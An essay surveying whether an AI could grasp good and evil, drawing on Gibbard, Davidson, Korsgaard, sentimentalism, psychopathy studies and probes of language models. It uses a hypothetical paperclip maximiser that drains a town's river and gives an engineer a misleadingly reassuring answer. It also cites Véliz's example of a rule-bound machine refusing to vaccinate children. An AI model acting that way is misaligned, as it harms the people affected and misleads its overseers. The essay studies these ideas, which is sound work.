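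Planning does bring standards of coherence with it, since plans can clash. Gibbard illustrates this with a puzzle from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Would you pay more to remove the only bullet, or to remove one bullet out of four? Most people would pay less when there are four, but standard decision theory implies that they should pay more. Removing one of four bullets raises your chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2. You would face the same chances if you first had to play with three bullets and then, if you survived, had to play with two unless you paid to remove both:

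Survival without paying = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

Survival if you pay = 1/2 × 1 = 1/2

Money hardly matters to you if you die in the first round. So removing one of four bullets should be worth as much to you as removing both bullets when there are two, and removing both is surely worth more than removing a single bullet.

A well-built maximiser would pass this test more reliably than people do, but the test only measures whether its preferences are coherent. An agent that meets the standard conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected amount of something, which could be paperclips. Gibbard says his theory leaves room for any coherent answer to what is right and wrong.

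### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, reaches a stronger conclusion by asking how anyone could find out what a stranger thinks. Suppose a man wants to see into the next valley. He can climb K1, which is easier but may not give him the view, or K2, which is harder but certainly will. Say that he values seeing the valley from K1 at 1, climbing K1 for nothing at 0, and climbing K2 at 0.5. If he thinks the probability of a view from K1 is *p*, then:

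Expected value of K1 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

He will climb K1 if *p* is more than 0.5, so an observer who sees him set off up K1 can infer that he thinks he'll probably get the view. But as with the two men and their umbrellas, she can infer this only if she already knows what he wants. If he only wanted an easy climb, he would choose K1 even if he expected to see nothing.

The observer faces the same problem with the stranger's words. To understand them, she needs to know what he believes and wants, but she would normally learn that by understanding his words. Davidson thinks she can work out his words, beliefs and wants together only by assuming that he is a good deal like her. If rain regularly causes him to accept a certain sentence, she should guess that the sentence means that it is raining. She should also assume that he wants many of the things she would want in his place.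 Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson thinks we must follow it to understand anyone at all. He holds that a creature we couldn't even in principle understand in this way would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'," and he concludes that all creatures with thoughts share our leading values.

Many philosophers doubt that a mind must be interpretable by us to think. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Hallvard Lillehammer sets that doubt aside and asks which values Davidson's argument would establish if the rest of it were sound. He finds that these values are basic and mostly formal, such as being consistent, taking all one's evidence into account, and acting on one's overall judgement. Davidson conceded that ideas of fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role when we work out what someone thinks. Lillehammer adds that communists,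 libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice, but that this shared belief establishes little if they can never agree on what justice requires.

Strange desires can also pass Davidson's test. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that anyone could intelligibly want a saucer of mud for no further reason. Lillehammer thinks Davidson's account may allow it, provided the person's other attitudes make sense and respond to the world much as ours do. A paperclip maximiser seems to qualify. It believes that steel bends and that rivers run downhill, it wants electricity, and it changes its forecasts when they fail. An interpreter could learn its language from all this and then discover that it wanted the electricity to make paperclips.

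The dissertation *Language and the Objectivity of Value* tries to extend Davidson's argument to ethics. It adapts Tyler Burge's claim that rational creatures have a concept of agency, which lets them take responsibility for some of their own attitudes. But a maximiser could take responsibility for its forecasts, by checking and correcting them, and still not think it owed anything to the people whose river it was draining. Lillehammer quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called an account like Davidson's "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true."

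Sharing our values is also different from having a concept of value. Wanting poverty to end isn't quite the same as judging that it would be good if poverty ended. Davidson finds it hard to see how the two could diverge entirely, but he also says they have no simple connection. His argument is mainly about wanting, but it comes closer to a normative concept when he claims that a creature can't think unless it has the concept of a mistake. If that is true, any machine that thinks can distinguish correct from incorrect, at least in its own beliefs.

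### Acting for reasons

Christine Korsgaard tries to get all the way to morality. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious creature can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so it needs a reason to act.
2. It finds reasons in how it thinks of itself, for example as a mother, a teacher or a citizen.
3. It could give up any one of these identities, but it needs some of them because it is a creature that acts for reasons. Korsgaard calls this its humanity. Anyone who values anything must therefore value their own humanity.
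4. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so anyone who values their own humanity must value other people's too.

The last step is the weakest. A maximiser could recognise that thirst gives the townspeople a reason to want their river back without regarding this as a reason for it to do anything. G. A. Cohen, in a reply in the same book, imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects on his code, endorses it, and feels bound by it to do hideous things. Korsgaard accepts that he has a real obligation, though she thinks he would give up the code if he reflected far enough. If she is wrong about that, an agent could act for reasons and have a demanding set of norms that are vicious.

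In a later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that acting means making oneself into a unified agent instead of a collection of impulses, and that nobody can do this without following moral principles. Philosophers call this sort of theory constitutivism, because it bases norms on what constitutes agency, much as the rules of chess constitute the game. In 2006, David Enoch objected that someone can always ask why they should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", which *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defines as a being that lacks the constitutive features of agency but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. If you tell a shmagent that it isn't really acting because it doesn't aim to constitute itself, it can reply that it is content to do something very similar to acting.

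Some constitutivists answer that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which is what agents do. This may work against a philosopher who raises the question, but it doesn't address a machine that never asks it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that Enoch's objection is much weaker than people suppose, because both sides misunderstand where the authority of the norms of agency comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, doctors may have duties to their patients even if none of them had a particular reason to go into medicine.

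Those answers may well save constitutivism as a theory of why norms bind agents, but they don't rule out a capable machine to which the norms don't apply. Korsgaard hasn't shown that agency leads to morality if "agency" means only prediction and planning. If it means something richer, such as reflecting on one's identity, a machine might predict and plan very well without being an agent. It could still build factories, and classifying it as a shmagent wouldn't protect the people living nearby.

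### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a species with many norms. The Pebblesorters think the most important thing in the world is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, though they can't explain what makes a heap correct. In early times they built heaps of 23 or 29. Then a leader named Biko declared that a heap of 91 was correct, and his followers built many more. Centuries later, educated opinion turned against 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

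The Pebblesorters haven't worked out that they approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They were right to give up 91, which is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's display was persuasive because 1,957 is 19 × 103. As they prepare to build an AI, most of them feel sure that a superintelligence would see at a glance that a heap of 8 is incorrect, because "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps". A superintelligence would see that 8 isn't prime, and could predict the Pebblesorters' verdict on any heap. It would then understand correctness descriptively, but that understanding would give it no reason to sort pebbles.

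In the fable, the only justified reason for Pebblesorters to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles. They apply "justified" to acts and use it to decide what to do, as we use "ought". "Correct heap" also looks very much like a moral concept, because they apply it to new cases, argue about it, revise their verdicts and act on the results. But "correct" describes the things they value most. Similarly, a woman who thinks that only happiness is worth pursuing doesn't use "happy" to mean "good". She can argue with someone who thinks knowledge is good too, and they aren't arguing about whether knowledge is a kind of happiness. On this reading, the Pebblesorters have a concept of what ought to be done and an extremely odd view about what falls under it.

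Yudkowsky has taken a different view elsewhere. He thinks humans and Pebblesorters don't really disagree, because humans are asking what is right and Pebblesorters are asking what is prime.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that suggests such creatures do disagree with us. It adapts an older one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a chemical other than H₂O. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "This isn't water" isn't contradicting them.

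On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But suppose that our use of "right" tracks whatever has the best consequences, while theirs tracks obedience to certain duties. A human says it is right to tell a lie that will save a life, and a twin says it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things and would not be contradicting each other. Most people who consider the case feel that the two disagree. This suggests that a word means "right" because of its role in guiding action, regardless of which property its use tracks.

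By the same reasoning, we should translate the Pebblesorters' "justified" as "justified", and conclude that they think we are wasting our lives. The case is less clear than Horgan and Timmons's, because the Pebblesorters care about arithmetic rather than about lies and lives, as the twins do. Davidson would add that two parties can disagree only if they already have a good deal in common, and we have plenty in common with the Pebblesorters, who eat, trade, fight wars and regret their mistakes.

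### When "ought" picks out something else

Matti Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what would follow if two concepts had the same role in guiding action but picked out different properties. He imagines a community guided by "ought*" instead of "ought". Its members might know what they ought* to do, and do it, without being wrong about any fact. We could tell them that they have no reason to go by "ought*", but they could answer that we have no reason* to go by "ought". McPherson's review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* starts from a similar idea. It seems we might have guided our lives by other normative concepts, so we can ask whether ours are the best ones for that purpose.

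One way to avoid this stand-off is to hold that a concept's role determines what it refers to. Everyone guided by a concept with the role of "ought" would then be talking about the same thing, and the Pebblesorters would be mistaken about it. Eklund doubts this, partly because it is mysterious how a role in motivating people could single out one property in the world. He discusses Gibbard's "last ought before action", the question that remains when someone knows all the facts and still has to decide what to do. Eklund is willing to grant that every normative thinker must have a concept with this role, but it doesn't follow that all such concepts refer to the same property.

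Even if the role did settle it, he thinks a similar problem could arise with more exotic communities, whose concepts had somewhat different roles and didn't match ours one for one. AIs might well be such a community, because most human planners have to live with other planners of about the same strength, and a machine might not need a concept shaped by that.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a word for whatever action its planning selects. A translator could reasonably render the word as "ought". If the word refers to whatever yields the most paperclips, and draining the river would do that, the machine is right to say that it ought to drain the river. If an engineer asked whether it ever did anything it ought not to do, it might honestly answer no. The engineer might find this reassuring, but it would mean only that the machine always does what yields the most paperclips.

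### "Not to be done" and "wrong"

These arguments can establish little more than that a machine that reflects on its plans has a concept of what is to be done. Gibbard's own account of moral concepts explains why that isn't enough for morality. He distinguishes thinking that an act is wrong from thinking that it is silly or imprudent. To think it wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. He describes this as something like planning what to feel, though he admits that people can't choose their feelings as they choose their actions. If you eat a piece of cake that I was hoping for, I may feel a flash of resentment, then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did. I have then judged that my resentment isn't warranted, and it may fade.

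When a paperclip maximiser rejects a plan to drain a river because protesters would probably stop the factory, it treats the plan as imprudent. It may also predict that the townspeople would be furious, but it can do both without judging that their fury would be warranted. To make that judgement, in Gibbard's sense, the machine would have to settle how to feel in the townspeople's place. If it settled this by its own goal, it would conclude that they should resent the protesters for reducing the number of paperclips and feel grateful to whoever drained the river. That would resemble a moral outlook, though a grotesque one. But a machine can decide what to do about a river without ever considering how anyone should feel about it. Gibbard attributes specifically moral claims to beings with our psychic makeup, and planning to make paperclips doesn't require that makeup.

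## The view that only a being with feelings can grasp good and evil

Gibbard explains wrongness partly in terms of guilt and resentment, and a paperclip maximiser may feel neither. Other philosophers give feeling an even larger role. They think a mind that had never suffered or enjoyed anything could learn every moral word and use it correctly, yet still not know what is so bad about torture. If they are right, a machine without feelings could have only a descriptive grasp of morality, however intelligent it became.

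### Learning from pain

In the 1980s, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. Jackson thought that when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato, she would obviously learn something new, which is what it is like to see red.

Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, adapts this argument to pain. Suppose a woman has never felt pain, but knows which nerves carry the signals and how much people pay dentists to avoid it. Then she burns her hand on a stove. Kahane argues that she gains normative knowledge as well as a new sensation. Presumably she now knows how bad pain is and why there is a reason to make it stop. A machine that felt nothing would never gain this knowledge. It could predict that people would call burning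 someone cruel, much as a person with no sense of humour can tell from the laughter that a joke was funny.

One reply is that the burned woman already knew pain was bad, because everyone had told her. David Lewis thought that when Mary sees the tomato, she gains only abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. The burned woman may likewise have gained the ability to imagine pain, which makes an old belief more vivid. People who have never had a kidney stone still know that kidney stones are bad, but they have had other pains to compare them with, and a machine might have had none.

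Knowing that pain is bad for oneself is also not enough to know that inflicting it on others is wrong. A torturer knows from experience what pain is like, and this helps him choose his methods. Some wrongs cause no pain, such as breaking a promise to a friend who has since died.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) applies a similar thought to algorithms. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise just as people do, but it would never feel sympathy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms are somewhat like moral zombies, and that neither could be moral agents.

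Véliz's main reason is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. People deciding what to do imagine the pain they might cause, and they flinch. A robot that offers to carry a woman's shopping has no idea what aching arms feel like, so on Véliz's view it is only following an instruction, and the woman's struggle gives it no reason to help. For an AI that feels nothing, she writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

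A moral agent in Véliz's sense must be answerable for what it does, which takes more than having a moral concept. Even if locking up a robot is pointless, the robot might still be able to tell a betrayal from a mistake. Véliz also worries that companies will escape responsibility if people blame the algorithms they build. That is a good reason to keep blaming the companies, but it has no bearing on what the algorithms understand.

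Véliz does predict some mistakes. A programmer who wanted a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but Véliz expects the machine to fail again in the next unforeseen situation, because it would still be following a stand-in for morality. This is a fair criticism of a list of rules, but it applies less clearly to a machine that has learned from millions of examples.

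Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm to do something by giving it good reasons. People can now get a language model to withdraw a recommendation by pointing out who it would hurt. She could reply that the model doesn't feel the force of the reason, but her case would then depend on something missing inside the model rather than on observable mistakes.

### Moral concepts and emotions

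Véliz bases her view on Hume's theory of motivation. Hume is also the best-known sentimentalist, someone who thinks moral concepts rest on emotions. He argued that you can examine every fact about a murder, but you won't find its wickedness until you notice your own disapproval.

On a sentimentalist theory, moral concepts require emotions such as guilt, anger or sympathy, as well as sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A creature that felt pleasure and pain but none of these emotions would know why burns are bad, yet on this view it could still lack the concept of wrong.

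Some experiments suggest that emotions influence moral judgements. Psychologists have used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at a neutral word, and those people then condemned other people's conduct more harshly. Others put people in a happy mood and found them more willing to let someone be used for the greater good. Other researchers haven't always been able to replicate such results. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, point out that even if the effects are real, some other process might determine whether an act seems wrong, while emotion affects only how wrong it seems.

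Even if humans got their moral concepts from their emotions, a mind without emotions might be able to learn those concepts from humans.

### The colour-blind physicist

A physicist who has only ever seen shades of grey still seems to have the concept of red, because she can sort things by colour and reason about red as well as anyone. With a spectrometer and a model of how a typical eye responds to light, she can work out that other people will say a tomato matches a fire engine. She needs the model because different mixtures of light can look equally red. She can also classify a new paint before anyone has looked at it, and infer that a driver who ignored a red light broke the law.

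A machine without feelings could do the same with cruelty, using a model of what hurts people in place of a model of the eye. Its concept would depend on the feelings of others, since there would be no cruelty if nobody had ever felt anything. But billions of people do have feelings, so the machine would have plenty to model.

The comparison works less well for moral judgement. When the physicist says that the tomato is red, she only has to mean what everyone else means. Someone who says that an act is wrong usually also takes a stand against it. A machine could say "wrong" whenever people would and still only be predicting what people would say. So the physicist's case is good evidence that a descriptive grasp doesn't require feeling, but it leaves open whether sincere moral judgement does.

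### Vulcans

David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, describes imaginary beings who seem to go further than the physicist. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. A Vulcan might still want to advance science or help her neighbours because she judged those things important.

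Chalmers mainly asks how people should treat such beings, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. But if his description makes sense, feeling isn't necessary for judging that something is worth doing.

Some philosophers think a being without feelings couldn't want anything. Kant seems to have thought that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would understand everything without being moved by any of it. Chalmers replies that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other. But their evidence comes from brains capable of both, so it doesn't show that a creature that had never liked anything could want something.

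Another critic, Declan Smithies, thinks Vulcans could have no good reason for what they do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn of a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear the news or music. The urge gives him no reason to turn them on. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan is different because she thinks her work matters. Smithies replies that this belief can only pass on a reason that came from somewhere else, and he thinks all such reasons come from feeling in the end. Chalmers points out that one could make the same complaint about mathematical beliefs, where justification also has to start somewhere.

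Chalmers can't prove his point just by describing Vulcans as making value judgements, since a sentimentalist would dispute that they can. But the sentimentalist has to say what a Vulcan doctor lacks if she sits up all night with a patient, explains why it would be wrong to leave, and turns down a bribe to go home. It would be strange to say that she doesn't know what "wrong" means.

No known person is a Vulcan. The closest is perhaps Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. It would be odd to conclude that she can't understand what is wrong with torture. But she has plenty of positive feelings, so she isn't a clear counterexample to Véliz's view.

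### Whether an AI has feelings

Whether a given AI feels anything is a separate question from whether a mind needs feelings to have a concept of good and evil. Véliz thinks that algorithms don't feel and that moral understanding requires feeling. She admits she can't prove that algorithms don't feel, but says there isn't enough evidence that they do, and suspects that feeling may require a body with a pulse that can race and skin that can sweat.

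Chalmers takes the possibility of conscious AI more seriously. He thinks current systems are closer to having perception and thought than to having pleasure or pain, partly because engineers have no standard way to build feelings in. Some suggest that the reward signal in reinforcement learning might amount to feeling, but few agree. So the first conscious AIs might be a sort of Vulcan. Véliz would expect their lack of feeling to keep them from understanding good and evil, but someone who believes Vulcans can make value judgements would not.

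Finding that an AI had feelings would not show that it understood good and evil, either. A machine might feel pleasure at every paperclip it made and pain at every one it lost. It would know from experience that some things feel good and others bad, but it might never consider whether anyone else felt anything.

### Psychopaths and the authority test

Researchers can test this view by studying psychopaths, who are probably the closest human equivalent of an intelligent mind without moral feelings. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that covers traits such as superficial charm, lack of remorse, shallow emotions and impulsiveness, and a history of antisocial behaviour. Many psychopaths have normal or above-average intelligence. In the 1830s, the British doctor James Prichard called a condition of this kind "moral insanity", and many people still assume that psychopaths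 can't tell right from wrong.

The best-known test of this assumption was originally for children. An experimenter asks whether it would be all right to talk in class, or to pull someone's hair, if the teacher allowed it. Neil Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say yes to the talking and no to the hair-pulling. Psychologists call the talking a conventional transgression, because it is wrong only if an authority forbids it, and the hair-pulling a moral one.

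In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths generally didn't. A psychopath might say that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is just as forbidden as hitting the waiter. Blair argued that psychopaths lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason not to hurt someone even when the authorities allow it.

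That explanation predicts the opposite of the mistake psychopaths made. If they didn't see suffering as a reason not to hurt someone, they should have said that hitting the waiter was fine as long as the manager allowed it. But Levy notes that they tended to say nothing was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. Offenders who hope to be released have an obvious motive to say that everything is forbidden.

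Cima and colleagues also note that the stories were written for children, so nobody knows how adult psychopaths would do on stories for adults. They add that young people with psychopathic traits seemed to make the opposite error, calling most things permissible, which is hard to explain by a lack of emotion that both groups share. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) compared boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores in a sample of 115 adolescent offenders. Under normal rules, the three groups were equally good at telling moral from conventional transgressions, though the boys with high scores tended to think both kinds more permissible.

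A larger study of adults tried to prevent offenders from giving whatever answers looked best. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners how many of the acts were moral transgressions and made them choose which ones, so condemning everything wasn't an option. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, though IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. However, a prisoner could do well on this version by guessing which acts other people would consider wrong, which requires only a descriptive grasp of morality.

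The test may also fail to pick out morality. Punching someone in the face is usually wrong, but it is acceptable in a boxing ring because the rules allow it. Someone who says that permission can affect whether hitting is wrong may simply be thinking of boxing.

### Moral dilemmas

Cima and colleagues used a different method, giving 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men who had committed no crime. In seven dilemmas, the harm was impersonal, as when someone flips a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14, it was personal, as when someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After each dilemma, the men answered yes or no to a question like "Would you do this?"

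All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. But with only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often.

"Would you do this?" is also a different question from "Is this acceptable?" Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, report that psychopathic traits affect people's answers to the first question but not the second. If that is right, Cima's question, which was the first kind, was more likely to reveal a difference, yet it didn't reveal a clear one.

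Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers who tested explicit moral judgement directly had not found consistent deficits in psychopaths. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas like Cima's. In others, participants ranked reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save one's wife's life, and researchers scored appeals to universal principles as more advanced than appeals to self-interest. None of the studies used the authority test.

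The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14. Squaring that gives about 0.02, so differences in psychopathy accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. According to Larsen, the analysis leaves open the possibility that psychopaths are no different from anyone else. The unpublished studies are consistent with that, but the overall correlation was statistically significant.

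These numbers have problems as a measure of moral understanding. Most of the participants were students or members of the public, few of whom would count as psychopaths. The analysis also treated a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit, though many moral philosophers would make the same choice.

Someone might push the man off the bridge out of concern for the five people on the track, or because the rule against killing means little to him. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of newer research, describes a way to separate these motives by varying the consequences and the rules independently. People with stronger psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to moral rules, but the results for consequences are mixed. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss the real problem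 because they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to anyone's distress. When its researchers asked separately about frightening people and injuring them, psychopathic traits affected the answers about fear. Together, these results suggest that psychopaths can classify most acts as right or wrong the way other people do, but weigh some considerations differently.

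### Knowing without caring

The title of Cima's paper sums up its conclusion, that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. There is fairly good evidence that they can usually say which acts are wrong, but it is less certain that they sincerely judge those acts to be wrong. According to Véliz, psychopaths know what other people think is right and wrong and can report it, but have no moral convictions of their own. That would make them like Hare's criminal, who uses "wrong" in inverted commas. Psychopaths could answer the authority test correctly whether they were making sincere moral judgments or only reporting what other people think.

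The claim that psychopaths don't care is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Cima and colleagues based it on the psychopaths' crimes and flat emotions. During a stressful task, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. But 35% of the other offenders were in hospital for murder, compared with 29% of the psychopaths. Since men with normal stress reactions had committed the same kinds of crime, committing a terrible crime doesn't by itself prove that a person lacks moral feeling.

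The blog post *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* defends the idea that psychopathy is "a disorder of moral appreciation". This could mean that psychopaths fail to understand something about wrongness, or that, like an amoralist, they understand it but aren't moved by it. The ambiguity of "appreciation" suits the evidence, because no experiment so far has distinguished between these two possibilities.

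### From psychopaths to machines

Psychopaths are sentient, so they aren't moral zombies. They get bored, enjoy themselves and feel pain, though Véliz cites evidence that the more callous ones tolerate pain better. She says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, so no finding about psychopaths could refute her. Psychopaths are a better test of sentimentalism, but an imperfect one, because their moral emotions may be weak rather than absent, and weak emotions might be enough for a child to learn what "wrong" means.

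Even if researchers established that psychopaths lack the concept of wrong because they lack empathy, this would show only that human brains need empathy to learn the concept. A machine might learn it another way. Similarly, damage to a small area of the brain can leave a person unable to read, but a scanner can read printed text without anything like that area.

If psychopaths have the concept of good and evil, we couldn't conclude much about machines from that either. A psychopath grows up in a human body, among people who feed, hurt, praise and punish him, and he learns early that they object to some of what he does. A machine might have none of these experiences, though a language model has trained on far more discussion of right and wrong than any child will hear.

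## The view that a machine that learns from people must acquire the concept

Language models learn by predicting what people write, which often depends on what those people think is right or wrong. Some researchers conclude that a model can't learn to predict text well without learning the distinction, even if its engineers never intended it to.

### The argument from prediction

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "When Anna found out that her brother had read her diary to his friends, she was". "Furious" is a better guess than "grateful". If he had shown her poems to a publisher at her request, "grateful" would be the better guess. The model could memorise that reading diaries leads to anger, but that rule would fail if Anna had asked her brother to read from the diary at her book launch.

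During training, a model incurs a penalty that depends on the probability, *p*, it gave to the word that actually comes next. The usual penalty is −log₂(*p*) bits. Suppose half of the sentences like Anna's end in anger and half in gratitude. A model that can't tell an injury from a favour can do no better than give each ending 50%, which costs it 1 bit per sentence. A model that can tell them apart, and gives 90% to an ending that turns out right nine times in ten, has an average penalty of:

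−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Training adjusts the model to lower the penalty. Text about people contains an enormous number of sentences like these, so training will tend to build the distinction into the model.

A model has limited capacity, and a single distinction that works for diaries, wills, parking spaces and so on takes up less of it than the thousands of separate rules the model could learn instead. The distinction also covers cases that never came up in training. The paperclip maximiser that had to predict a town's resentment had the same reason to keep track of who caused a loss and whether they meant to.

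The argument does not show what form the distinction takes. A model might predict people well using several narrower concepts, such as theft, insult and disobedience, without ever combining them into a general concept like "wrong". The argument also supports only the conclusion that the model would have a descriptive grasp of morality, since the penalty depends on whether Anna is furious, not on whether she should be.

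### Natural abstractions

In his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth tries to explain when a learner will represent something in a simple form. He begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. Because the model could predict anything they did, it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to find them. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest has the same problem with trees, so good prediction doesn't guarantee a simple representation. Yet real neural networks often represent trees simply, for example with a single artificial neuron that activates when a picture contains a tree.

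According to Wentworth, "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. A hiker on the next hill can see how tall a tree is and whether it has leaves, but he can't detect the exact position of each molecule in its bark, because random disturbances in the air drown out any effect it has. A learner with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and discarding the rest, so different learners should arrive at similar summaries.

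Human values might be too messy to summarise this way, because evolution assembled them from whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that a tree is also "a complicated pile of organic spaghetti code", yet networks summarise trees well. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, with values as part of the information it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. He puts the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values at about 70%. He also admits that natural abstractions may be the wrong way to think about the subject, and that people might not recognise the representation if they found it.

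Critics object that nobody has proved that practical learners must settle on the same abstractions. Human values, in Wentworth's sense, are also not the same as morality. A summary of what people want would include sugar, sleep and the admiration of their neighbours, and a machine could predict much of human behaviour from these without any concept of good or evil.

Human languages offer a rough test of which concepts are natural abstractions, because each community has had to find its own useful summaries. Every language seems to have words for "good" and "bad", but not all seem to have a word for "evil", so "good" and "bad" look like better candidates than "evil" does.

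A machine that learns from text may acquire moral concepts even if morality is not a natural abstraction. The offside rule in football is a human invention that no one could discover by studying the pitch and the ball, but a model trained on enough match reports will learn it. Finding moral concepts inside a language model would therefore be weak evidence that a machine with no exposure to people would develop them too.

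### Linear probes

Researchers can look inside a model for a representation of morality. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A probe for betrayal, for example, classifies a sentence as being about betrayal if the score is positive. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and b equal to zero, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the answer is yes. Researchers adjust the probe's weights, without changing the model, until the probe classifies a set of labelled sentences correctly, then test it on new ones.

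The probe is deliberately just a weighted sum, so it can succeed only if the model has already computed most of what is needed to recognise betrayal. A more powerful classifier might learn to recognise betrayal by itself, so its success would be weak evidence about what the model has learned.

The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers can compare the directions for two concepts. They usually do this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

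### Six moral directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used probes to study three models from the research institute Ai2, one with about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and two with about 7 billion each. All three had been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so later training in good behaviour can't explain the results.

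The probes are based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Reblitz-Richardson used six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, there were 40 sentences about it and 40 morally neutral sentences that matched them in length, structure and topic. An AI wrote the sentences, starting from examples written by hand.

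In the smallest model, every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%. The probes' directions are more informative. The six directions would have been almost identical if the model had a single detector for moral subjects, and at right angles if it treated the concerns as unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with only 0.013 for six non-moral probes for things like tense, grammar and sentiment, so the moral directions are distinct but related.

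The directions also appeared early. Before training, the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 steps their accuracy was 97%, and over the next 31,000 steps the directions slowly moved apart. The argument from prediction would lead one to expect this, since the network had been rewarded only for prediction.

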